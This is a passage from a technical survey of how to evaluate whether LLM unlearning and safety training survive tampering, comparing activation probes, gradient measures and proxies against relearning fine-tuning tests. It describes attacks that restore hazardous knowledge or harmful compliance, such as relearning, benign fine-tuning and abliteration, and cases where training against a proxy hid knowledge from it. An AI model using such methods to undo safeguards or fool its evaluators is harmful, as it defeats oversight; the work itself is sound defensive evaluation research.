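| Unique to the original (bits) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 | not reported |
| Residual (bits) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Sum (bits) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 | |

With equal numbers of texts in each group, a probe that is always equally confident and right 86% of the time extracts about 0.41 bits. The RMU figure corresponds to a probe that is right about two-thirds of the time, and the figure for the retrained model to one that is right about 53% of the time, which is little better than guessing. The methods ranked in the same order on Gemma and Qwen models, again with RMU lowest.

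The bits removed and the bits left should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the total is the information in the original model's activations, which can't depend on the method applied later. Goel and colleagues don't explain why the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89. If the original activations really contain 0.89 bits, gradient ascent either removed 0.48 bits instead of the reported 0.22 or left more than 0.41 behind. The order of the methods may still be right, but the amounts are doubtful.

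A bigger limitation is that the probes detect whether a text was in the forget set, not whether the model knows the answer. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about certain authors has to recognise those authors, so its activations would reveal the forget set even if it had lost every fact about them. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they study membership and leave specific attributes to future work.

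It's also unclear why membership can be predicted so well from the original model's activations. That model learned about the forgotten and retained authors in the same way, before any unlearning. A probe might learn to recognise the forgotten authors' names. But the names appear in the questions, so the probe should then work on the retrained model too, and that model's score is almost zero. Both results would make sense if the forget set were compared with material the original model was never trained on, but the examples in the paper include questions about retained authors.

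### Does residual knowledge predict attacks?

Goel and colleagues then attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning them on a small benign dataset or by removing a direction from their activations. The table shows how strongly each attack's success was associated with residual knowledge and with a membership-inference score, which is an estimate, based on a model's outputs, of whether a text was in its training data.

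| Model family | Fine-tuning: residual knowledge | Fine-tuning: membership inference | Removing a direction: residual knowledge | Removing a direction: membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Residual knowledge was the better predictor in all six comparisons. The paper calls the reported numbers regression coefficients in one place and correlations in another, so it is unclear which they are. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 36% to 50% of the variation in how well fine-tuning worked. The attacks covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters, which excludes the Llama and Gemma models in the main results.

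Forget quality would have been a more useful baseline, because evaluators already measure it. For the Qwen model it ranks the five methods in the same order as residual knowledge does, and for Llama only SimNPO and RMU change places. A model that has forgotten poorly will tend to have high residual knowledge and be easy to attack, so some association would appear even if probes added nothing to an ordinary test of the outputs. Someone comparing two checkpoints that both seem to have forgotten needs to know whether residual knowledge still predicts how easily each can be attacked when forget quality is equal, and Goel and colleagues don't report that.

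They also turn the two probes into a score for each question:

risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|),

where p₁ and p₂ are the original and unlearned models' probabilities that the question belongs to the forget set. The score is high only when both probabilities are high and close together. One forgotten author's question scored 0.82, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, while another scored 0.12 because the probability had fallen from 0.95 to 0.17. Goel and colleagues use the score to decide which questions a deployed model should decline to answer. An evaluator could also use it to guess which facts will return first, and a relearning run would show whether the guess was right.

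### Gradients on the forgotten material

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure what unlearning did to a model's gradients instead of its activations. Their main measure is CoFi, short for Concept Fisher. For each weight i and a set of texts C, it takes the average squared gradient,

Fᵢ(C; θ) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x; θ)/∂θᵢ)²,

which is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix used earlier to measure curvature. The CoFi shift compares the original weights θ with the unlearned weights θ′:

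shift = 100% · ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖.

Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift separately for the forget set, for related material the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. The percentages are hard to take literally. For NPO, the shift on the forget set was 6%, even though perplexity there rose by a factor of about 10³¹. They compute the squared gradients on a logarithmic scale, which may explain why the percentage is so small.

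They used twelve methods to unlearn WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained eleven of the resulting checkpoints on 50 documents from the forget set. In the table, accuracy is the average over the biology and cybersecurity questions, and the last two columns are in percentage points. LoKU+FILA, ATU, RSV and Obliviate are other unlearning methods.

| Method | CoFi shift, forget set | CoFi shift, general text | Accuracy lost in unlearning | Accuracy regained |
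|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.6% | 0.2% | 5 | 6 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 0.2% | 28 | 27 |
| SimNPO | 6.6% | 2.2% | 18 | 17 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4% | 0.5% | 31 | 30 |
| NPO | 6.1% | 1.9% | 17 | 16 |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.2% | 12.2% | 34 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 15.3% | 31 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 11.4% | 31 | 0 |
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | under 1% | about 0 | about 0 |

Over the eleven checkpoints, the rank correlation between the CoFi shift on the forget set and the accuracy regained was 0.65. Checkpoints with a larger shift tended to regain more accuracy, so a large change in the gradients is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

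Most of that correlation comes from separating the checkpoints that unlearning had barely changed from the rest. Among the five checkpoints in the top rows, the rank correlation is −0.3. DPO had the largest shift of the five and regained the least.

The last two columns suggest a simpler predictor. Each of those five checkpoints regained about 95% or more of the accuracy it had lost, and all ended close to the original model's accuracy. Ranking the eight checkpoints that hadn't collapsed by accuracy lost in unlearning gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy regained. An ordinary accuracy test before and after unlearning would therefore have predicted recovery better than CoFi did. Because almost all the lost accuracy returned in every case, there were hardly any differences in durability for CoFi to predict. A shorter relearning run, tested after every few steps, might have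 revealed some.

CoFi was more useful for identifying collapse. The three methods with general-text shifts above 11% regained almost nothing, but their general-knowledge accuracy had also fallen from 66% to about 25%, which is chance. Judged by relearning alone, they would have seemed the most durable. The rule isn't reliable on every model. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also counted as globally destructive, but that checkpoint regained 17 points.

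The full TRIAGE evaluation, which also measures curvature and fluency, took two to three hours per checkpoint. An unlearning run of 500 batches took 10 to 15 minutes on the same machine, so the relearning run probably took less time than the evaluation meant to complement it.

### Why RMU looks clean in one study and not in the other

In Goel and colleagues' audit, RMU left the least knowledge in all three model families. But in TRIAGE it regained 27 points, more than any other method except its variant, Adaptive-RMU.

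Part of the conflict comes from measuring recovery in points. RMU regained more points than NPO mainly because it had suppressed more. As a share of what was lost, RMU regained 99% and NPO 95%. TRIAGE is therefore weak evidence that RMU is worse than other methods, though it is strong evidence that RMU wasn't clean in that experiment.

The data also differ. The audit used fictional authors that the model had learned by fine-tuning, while TRIAGE used hazardous knowledge from pre-training, which may be harder to remove. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because RMU also failed on fine-tuned facts, both in Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment and in the TOFU tests in *Not All Change Is Damage*.

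How strongly each team applied the method may also matter. In the audit, RMU removed 0.81 bits on TOFU, but most of Ataee and Triantafillou's TOFU runs hardly changed the model's gradients. They point out that removing a few facts added by fine-tuning may need only a small change, so a near-zero shift could mean either success or failure.

The most likely explanation is that the probes read activations, which RMU disrupts. A linear probe on the final layer can then recover little, even though most of the knowledge is still in the weights and a little fine-tuning can make it usable again. NPO and gradient ascent change the output probabilities without directly targeting the activations, so a probe can recover more knowledge. If this is right, the residual knowledge measure is biased in favour of methods that target activations.

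RMU could instead have biased the residual knowledge score upward by pushing all the forgotten texts in the same direction, which would have made them easy for a probe to pick out. The low score suggests that this didn't happen at the final layer, but Goel and colleagues don't examine whether it did.

In Che and colleagues' comparison, however, RMU withstood tampering better than the other methods that had left the model useful. Measuring both residual knowledge and relearning on the same RMU checkpoints would easily settle the conflict. Goel and colleagues attacked models from all their methods but report only the overall association, so RMU's own result isn't available.

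### Comparing with a model that never learned

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its success comes from its own training. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show how large that share can be. They made image classifiers forget whole classes, then trained a linear probe on the final features to recognise every class, including the forgotten ones. They did the same with classifiers trained from scratch without those classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent. Without the probe, the unlearned classifiers' accuracy on these classes was always below 6%.

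| Pictures and number of classes forgotten | Original | Retrained without them | Random labels | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 | 62.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly leaves the features intact and disconnects them from the final layer. They got similar results on the usual tests by changing only the final layer, which left every feature unchanged.

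But a probe still recognised a forgotten class 77% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100 in retrained classifiers that had never been trained on it, because general-purpose features are good enough for the probe to learn a new class. When one CIFAR-100 class was forgotten, all three unlearning methods scored below the retrained model, so the probe gives no evidence that any knowledge survived. The evidence is much better for twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes, where the unlearned models scored at least 24 points above the retrained one. Goel and colleagues' retrained model scored almost zero because their probes predicted whether an invented author's biography belonged to the forget set, and nothing in the biography indicates that, whereas a picture's class is visible in the picture.

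Retrained models also differ from one another. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore trained ten of them without one CIFAR-10 class and checked whether unlearned models fell within their normal range. They measured similarity with CKA (centred kernel alignment). If X and Y hold two models' activations, with one row per image, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar one model's activations are for a pair of images, and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the products. CKA is 1 when both models have the same pattern of similarities, even if one model's activations are a rotated or enlarged version of the other's.

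On images of the forgotten class, the similarity between retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. All seven unlearning methods scored below that range. Yong and colleagues then retrained some of the models on five images of the forgotten class until they recognised it 90% of the time.

| Model | CKA with retrained models | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
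|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | none recovered | none recovered |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any retrained model and kept more of their other abilities, so some useful knowledge probably survived. But similarity to a retrained model doesn't predict how fast a model recovers. POUR-D was slightly closer to the retrained models than SSD but recovered in about half the time. Amnesiac was by far the least similar and never recovered. Low similarity, as measured by CKA, means that a model differs from one that never learned the class, but the difference could come from surviving knowledge or from damage. SCRUB's fast recovery is also misleading, because a model that recognises the forgotten class and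 gets every other class wrong may be giving the same answer to every input.

All of this comes from small image classifiers. For large language models, ten retrained controls are realistic only when the forgotten facts came from fine-tuning.

### Changes in dominant components

When unlearning has changed the activations in a way that fine-tuning easily reverses, probes can understate how much knowledge will return. Activations vary much more in a few dominant directions than in the rest. The dominant directions are active on nearly all text, while the minor ones are active on little of it. Sondej and colleagues designed RepSelect to leave the dominant directions alone, because relearning mostly uses them.

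A single linear layer shows why. Suppose unlearning has changed the layer's weights, and plain gradient descent on a squared loss is moving them back. Along an input direction whose average squared size is s, each step multiplies the remaining change by 1 − ηs, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, the change halves at every step along a dominant direction with s = 50, but takes 139 steps to halve along a minor direction with s = 0.5.

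A weight change of a given size moves the output in proportion to √s, so a change along the minor direction has to be ten times as large as one along the dominant direction to have the same effect. Unlearning methods that minimise side effects or the size of the update will therefore tend to change the weights along the dominant directions, where the change is easiest to undo. Adaptive optimisers would narrow the gap in speed, as they did in the two-weight example.

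A simple probe's result depends mostly on the dominant components, so disrupting them could sharply lower measured residual knowledge even if a few steps of training on almost any text would reverse the change. RMU's low score and fast recovery would fit this pattern, though neither the audit nor TRIAGE separated dominant from minor components. An evaluator with both models could check by running the original model on ordinary text, finding the main directions of its activations at each layer, and calculating how much of the weight change lies along them.

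Probes and CKA, like the representation scores for training data, can't detect differences only in the scale of the weights, such as the one between the two versions of BERT-Tiny.

### Probing for the answer

An evaluator could make a probe more relevant to relearning by training it to identify the correct answer to a question instead of whether the question belongs to the forget set. With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator could pair each question with each of its options, record the activations, and train the probe to pick out the correct option on some of the forgotten facts. The evaluator should then test the probe on other, independent facts, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

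Evaluators should also run the same probe on a control model that never learned the facts. If the probe picks the right option 60% of the time on the unlearned model and 55% on the control, most of its success comes from clues in the wording or from what the probe itself has learned. A score well above the control's would be good evidence that the facts are still there, while a score at the control's level would be much weaker evidence that they are gone. The knowledge could be in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or in weights that the disrupted activations no longer reach, so a checkpoint that scores at the control's level still needs the relearning test.

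## Deciding when an attack-free proxy can stand in for the fine-tuning test

An attack-free proxy is a measurement meant to predict a model's fragility without training the model on attack data. Evaluators would save a lot of work if they could skip fine-tuning tests, such as the relearning test, whenever a proxy gave a reassuring result. Before relying on a proxy, an evaluator needs evidence that it has ranked other checkpoints correctly, but much of the published evidence comes from checkpoints that an ordinary safety test could have told apart.

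### Matching the checkpoints first

Suppose a proxy tracks only how often a model misbehaves today. The invented numbers below show how it would perform on eight checkpoints. A higher score predicts greater fragility.

| Checkpoint | Present ASR | Proxy score | Fine-tuning steps to 50% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.11 | 350 |
| B | 2% | 0.12 | 250 |
| C | 2% | 0.13 | 400 |
| D | 2% | 0.14 | 300 |
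| E | 20% | 0.31 | 80 |
| F | 20% | 0.32 | 40 |
| G | 20% | 0.33 | 100 |
| H | 20% | 0.34 | 60 |

The rank correlation between the proxy score and fragility is 0.76 across all eight checkpoints but exactly zero within each group of four, so the proxy is useless for choosing between two checkpoints that both have an ASR of 2%.

The problem is harder to see when present ASR varies smoothly. If a proxy correlates with present ASR at 0.8, and present ASR correlates with fragility at 0.7, the proxy will correlate with fragility at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even if it carries no information about fragility beyond what present ASR already provides.

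A validation study therefore needs checkpoints that behave alike before they are attacked. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a practical way to get them. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch of two unlearning runs, ran the same relearning attack on each, and compared checkpoints with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten questions. They were comparing unlearning methods, but the same checkpoints could test a proxy.

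For refusals, the two Llama checkpoints with extra refusal training in *When Safety Routing Breaks* are a matched pair, because both had an attack success rate of 0% before benign fine-tuning and their rates differed afterward. The weakened models that Jiang and colleagues built would be a good addition, along with their parent models.

### A proxy tested against relearning

The most useful validation so far comes from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. Their proxy, J-Access, estimates how close a forgotten fact still is to a model's output. They use questions that point to one of TOFU's fictional authors without giving the name, and keep only those where the model doesn't produce the name itself. They then translate the activation h at a middle or late layer into token scores:

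z = W · norm(J h),

where J is a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer carries through to a later one, averaged over ordinary text, and W is the model's own map from activations to tokens. A fact counts as accessible if part of the author's name ranks in the top ten at any of the chosen layers. If A is the share of accessible facts,

J-Access = [A(unlearned) − A(never trained)] / [A(original) − A(never trained)].

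A score of 1 means the facts are as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means they are no more accessible than in a model trained without those authors. The median score across 398 public unlearned checkpoints was 0.69.

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of these checkpoints on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the remaining ones. They set the attack rules and the definition of success in advance, and subtracted from the results whatever the never-trained model gained from the same fine-tuning.

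| What J-Access had to predict | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Extent of recovery, all attacked checkpoints | 0.35 |
| The same, adjusted for present forgetting and general ability | 0.33 |
| The same, within each unlearning method | 0.45 |
| The same, only among checkpoints that pass a test of forgetting | 0.18 |
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |

The adjusted figure is encouraging, because a proxy that only tracked present behaviour would have fallen close to zero. But the relevant figure for comparing two checkpoints that both seem to have forgotten is the 0.18, which is weak. The −0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on the number of steps until the forgotten answers regain half their original probability. A checkpoint that starts nearer that level gets there sooner, and only the figure for the extent of recovery was adjusted for present behaviour.

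J-Access also couldn't predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that didn't, it picked out the one that came back about half the time, which is about what guessing would achieve.

### Settling the choices in advance

An evaluator should specify the proxy as well as the attack before seeing any results. For example, one version of J-Access had an AUC of 0.555 on individual facts. When Song and colleagues used the direction they had committed to beforehand, the AUC was 0.504, which is hardly better than guessing.

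The choice of layer matters even more. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) take the activation for a question about, say, Harry Potter and subtract the activation for the same question with the name replaced. These differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Over about 45 unlearned checkpoints, the strongest correlations between scatter and attack success were about 0.5 in absolute value. When the researchers searched every layer, the strongest reached 0.89, but on only 15 checkpoints. They corrected for the number of tests, which makes a fluke less likely. But the strongest of many noisy correlations still tends to be an overestimate, so other researchers should test that layer on new checkpoints before using it.

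Removing one checkpoint at a time and recomputing the correlation is a quick check on a small study. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) did this for the correlation between a model's loss after pre-training and its accuracy after fine-tuning, and found that leaving out a single checkpoint could noticeably change the correlation's size and even its sign.

The evaluator should also decide beforehand which checkpoints to leave out. Chen and colleagues removed models whose general ability had collapsed before comparing their score, FRAG, with weight distance. This was sensible because collapsed models had some of the largest distances and so would have looked robust.

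### Holding out attacks and model families

A proxy that predicts how well one attack works can fail to predict another, or even predict the opposite of what happens. In the study by Peleg and colleagues, prompts containing worked examples recovered less knowledge from checkpoints with more scattered activations (a correlation of −0.51). Steering the activations directly recovered more knowledge from checkpoints that scored higher on a related measure of scatter (+0.48). An evaluator who had validated scatter as a proxy on one attack would have ranked checkpoints in the wrong order for the other. The prompt attack also recovered almost nothing on average, so the −0.51 correlation mostly reflects very small differences between checkpoints.

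They also ran one of the few direct comparisons between proxies, testing theirs against older measures of how much unlearning had changed the activations. Theirs did better on the prompt attack (0.57 against 0.38 in size), about equally well on steering (0.45 against 0.43), and slightly worse on an automated search for jailbreak text (0.32 against 0.37). None of the attacks was fine-tuning, so the study can't show which proxy would best predict relearning.

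Che and colleagues have a good design for holding out an attack. They tested whether tampering with a model predicts how well prompt attacks will work, and some tests used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the authors affiliated with the institute could see. The correlations were weaker than for the published attacks, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted to some extent how well the private attack worked. A proxy's developers could similarly give their frozen scores to another team and let that team choose the fine-tuning.

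A proxy that works in one model family also needs to be checked in others. Chen and colleagues developed FRAG on Llama models, then tried it on three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. FRAG ranked the three correctly, but a random ranking would be right one time in six. The data filter in *Follow the Gradient* transferred from a Qwen model to other families. But in the harder task of tracing generally harmful answers to insecure code, gradients from models not yet trained on the code did little better than chance when the answers came from another family.

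### How many checkpoints are enough

In the TRIAGE study, Ataee and Triantafillou found a correlation of 0.65 between their gradient measure and relearning over 11 checkpoints. To get an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n checkpoints, convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two ends back. Here z is 0.775 and the margin is 0.693, so the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.90. (It is slightly wider for a rank correlation, as this one is.) The proxy could be nearly useless or excellent.

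If the proxy scores and the fine-tuning test results both follow a bell curve and have correlation r, the chance that the proxy picks the more fragile of two checkpoints is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. The table shows what a measured correlation of 0.65 would mean with more checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | 95% interval | Chance of picking the more fragile of two |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.08 to 0.90 | 53% to 86% |
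| 30 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 62% to 81% |
| 80 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 67% to 78% |
| 200 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 69% to 76% |

About 80 checkpoints is a sensible target. For a measured correlation of 0.65, that many puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 0.5, and going to 200 adds little. With four fine-tuning runs per checkpoint at $20 a run, 80 checkpoints would cost $6,400. Even if the correlation were known to be exactly 0.65, the proxy would misrank two checkpoints more than a quarter of the time. J-Access had a correlation of 0.18 among checkpoints that pass a test of forgetting, which means it would rank two of them correctly about 56% of the time.

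These calculations treat the checkpoints as independent, but they often aren't, so Che and colleagues don't use their p-values as formal tests. A rough correction divides the number of checkpoints by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number saved from each training run and c is how similar those checkpoints are. With m = 8 and an assumed c of 0.8, Che and colleagues' 65 checkpoints count for about 10. Adding independent runs therefore helps much more than adding checkpoints from the same run. Che and colleagues also tested nine models with refusal training and found no clear relation between tampering and prompt attacks, but the sample was small.

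Noise in the fine-tuning test can also make a good proxy look bad. Let B be the standard deviation of the real differences between checkpoints, σ the standard deviation between repeat runs, and k the number of runs per checkpoint. Even a perfect proxy can then be expected to correlate only

√[B² / (B² + σ²/k)]

with the measured result. If B and σ are both 17 points, the figure that Lee and colleagues found between repeat runs of Gemma, this limit is 0.71 with one run and 0.89 with four.

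### A screening example

Proxies are most useful when there are too many checkpoints to test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public models labelled as derived from four small base models. The researchers filtered these by keyword, had a language model score their documentation, and typically picked three or four high scorers per base. This method suits a research sample, but using it as a safety screen would exclude the least documented models, which may need testing most.

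Suppose instead that an evaluator screens 1,000 checkpoints, 20 of which are fragile, using a proxy that catches 80% of the fragile ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Fragile | Not fragile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The evaluator needs 114 full tests instead of 1,000. Only 14% of the flagged checkpoints are fragile, so the evaluator should run the full test before calling a flagged checkpoint fragile.

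At ten runs per checkpoint and $20 a run, skipping 886 tests saves $177,200, or about $44,000 for each of the four fragile checkpoints the screen misses. The screen is worth using if letting a fragile checkpoint through would do less harm than that on average. It is also worth using if the evaluator can afford only 114 tests, since choosing checkpoints at random would find about two of the 20 fragile ones.

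Four misses are much harder to accept when the models hold dangerous knowledge and their weights are about to become public, because nobody can recall the weights after release. They are also hard to accept when a publisher may have planted a hidden change. The 80% comes from checkpoints that weren't designed to pass the proxy, and a publisher who knows the proxy can try to build one that it misses.

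The 80% figure is uncertain. If it came from catching 16 of 20 fragile checkpoints in a validation study, its 95% interval is about 58% to 92%, so the expected number of misses could be between two and eight.

Screening helps much less with only two checkpoints, especially if the evaluator already has a reason for suspicion. If the evaluator thinks a checkpoint has a 50% chance of being fragile, a negative result from the same proxy lowers that chance only to 18%. Running the fine-tuning test on both checkpoints costs a few hundred dollars.

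### Should evaluators skip the fine-tuning test?

People who favour proxies have other arguments besides cost. A harmful fine-tuning test produces a model that complies with harmful requests or has regained hazardous knowledge, and that model could leak. The evaluator also has to collect harmful training data, which some organisations won't allow. And the result can depend heavily on the fine-tuning settings, as when a retest of TAR with different settings changed the verdict. A proxy that measured some underlying property of the checkpoint would avoid these problems.

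Nobody has shown that any proxy measures such a property. Developers have to validate a proxy against particular attacks, so it also depends on the recipes for those attacks, and the reversed correlations in Peleg and colleagues' study show how badly a proxy can generalise. The concern about creating harmful models is a better argument for using a proxy, particularly when the test involves hazardous knowledge. Benign fine-tuning avoids the need for harmful data, but a fragile checkpoint may still become harmful during the test, so the evaluator should keep the copies secure and delete them afterwards.

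The strongest reason to keep the fine-tuning test is that developers can train a model to do well on a proxy. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning objective. With the strongest penalty, the score improved, falling from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. A separate measure of how deeply the knowledge had been removed barely changed. The training had apparently made the knowledge harder for the proxy to detect without removing it. The rise in recovery may not be general, since the experiment used three seeds per setting and one way of applying the penalty, but it gave no sign that a better score meant safer weights.

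The probe-trained checkpoints in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* are a similar case, and a probe-based proxy would be unreliable for models trained that way.

Supporters of proxies can fairly reply that fine-tuning tests cover only a sample of possible attacks, and that developers can train against these tests too. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model hardened with a defence called SEAM. Abliteration, which involves no fine-tuning, raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) above 70% on all three sets of harmful prompts.

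Benign fine-tuning tests also cover only a sample of possible training runs. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned several models on ordinary tasks. On average, a 1-billion-parameter Llama became more harmful, two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they started, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen became less harmful. On two of the datasets, the Qwen models' harmfulness also varied widely during training, so the result could depend on when the evaluator stopped training.

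This is a good argument for running several kinds of fine-tuning and adding other attacks, but a weak one for replacing the test with a proxy. Unlike a fine-tuning run, a bad proxy score can't prove that a model's safety will fail, and a good score is weaker evidence of durability than surviving the runs. For now, proxies are best used to decide which checkpoints to test first and to suggest which data to use in the tests, but they shouldn't be used to approve an important checkpoint.

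### What developers and evaluators do now

Few developers have to choose between the proxy and the fine-tuning test yet, because few report results from either. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, tampering tests had no standard procedure as of March 2026, and most technical reports on frontier open-weight models left them out.

Who runs the test also matters. The same paper notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, while other teams have found that the best defences withstand several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the gap is a good reason to have an outside team run at least some of the attacks. The paper also warns that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on the evaluations they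 choose.

### What a report on two checkpoints should state

A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and see where it might not apply. The report should therefore give:

- **The checkpoints.** Exact versions of both, how they are related, and what the publisher says about the training in between.
- **How well they match today.** ASR on the same prompts with its margin of error, the divergence between their output probabilities on harmful prompts, and their capability scores.
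- **The safety behaviour and the judge.** The choice of test matters, since Hossain and colleagues found that rises in StrongREJECT after tampering correlated only 0.54 to 0.71 with rises on three other safety tests.
- **The later training.** The data, optimiser, step sizes and budget, how many settings the evaluator tried on each checkpoint, and which of these choices came before the results. Organisations can share harmful data and exact attack settings privately.
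- **The whole curve.** Safety and capability at each test point for both checkpoints, with the number of steps to a threshold chosen beforehand.
- **Repeat runs.** The difference between the checkpoints in every run, as well as the average and the worst case. Tang and Khanna report an added training objective this way, with a recovery score lower by 0.101 on average (standard deviation 0.032) and lower in all three seeds.
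- **Any proxy.** Its score on both checkpoints, the settings fixed in advance, the matched checkpoints, families and attacks that support it, and whether the publisher could have trained against it.
- **What the evaluator left out.** Kinds of data, attacks and triggers that the tests didn't cover.

The conclusion should be no broader than the tests, as in this invented example: "Both checkpoints refused at least 98% of 500 harmful requests. We then fine-tuned each checkpoint with LoRA on two benign datasets, with five runs per dataset. The suspect reached a 50% attack success rate after a median of 40 steps, while the reference stayed below 10% for all 2,000 steps. We did not test harmful data or full fine-tuning."
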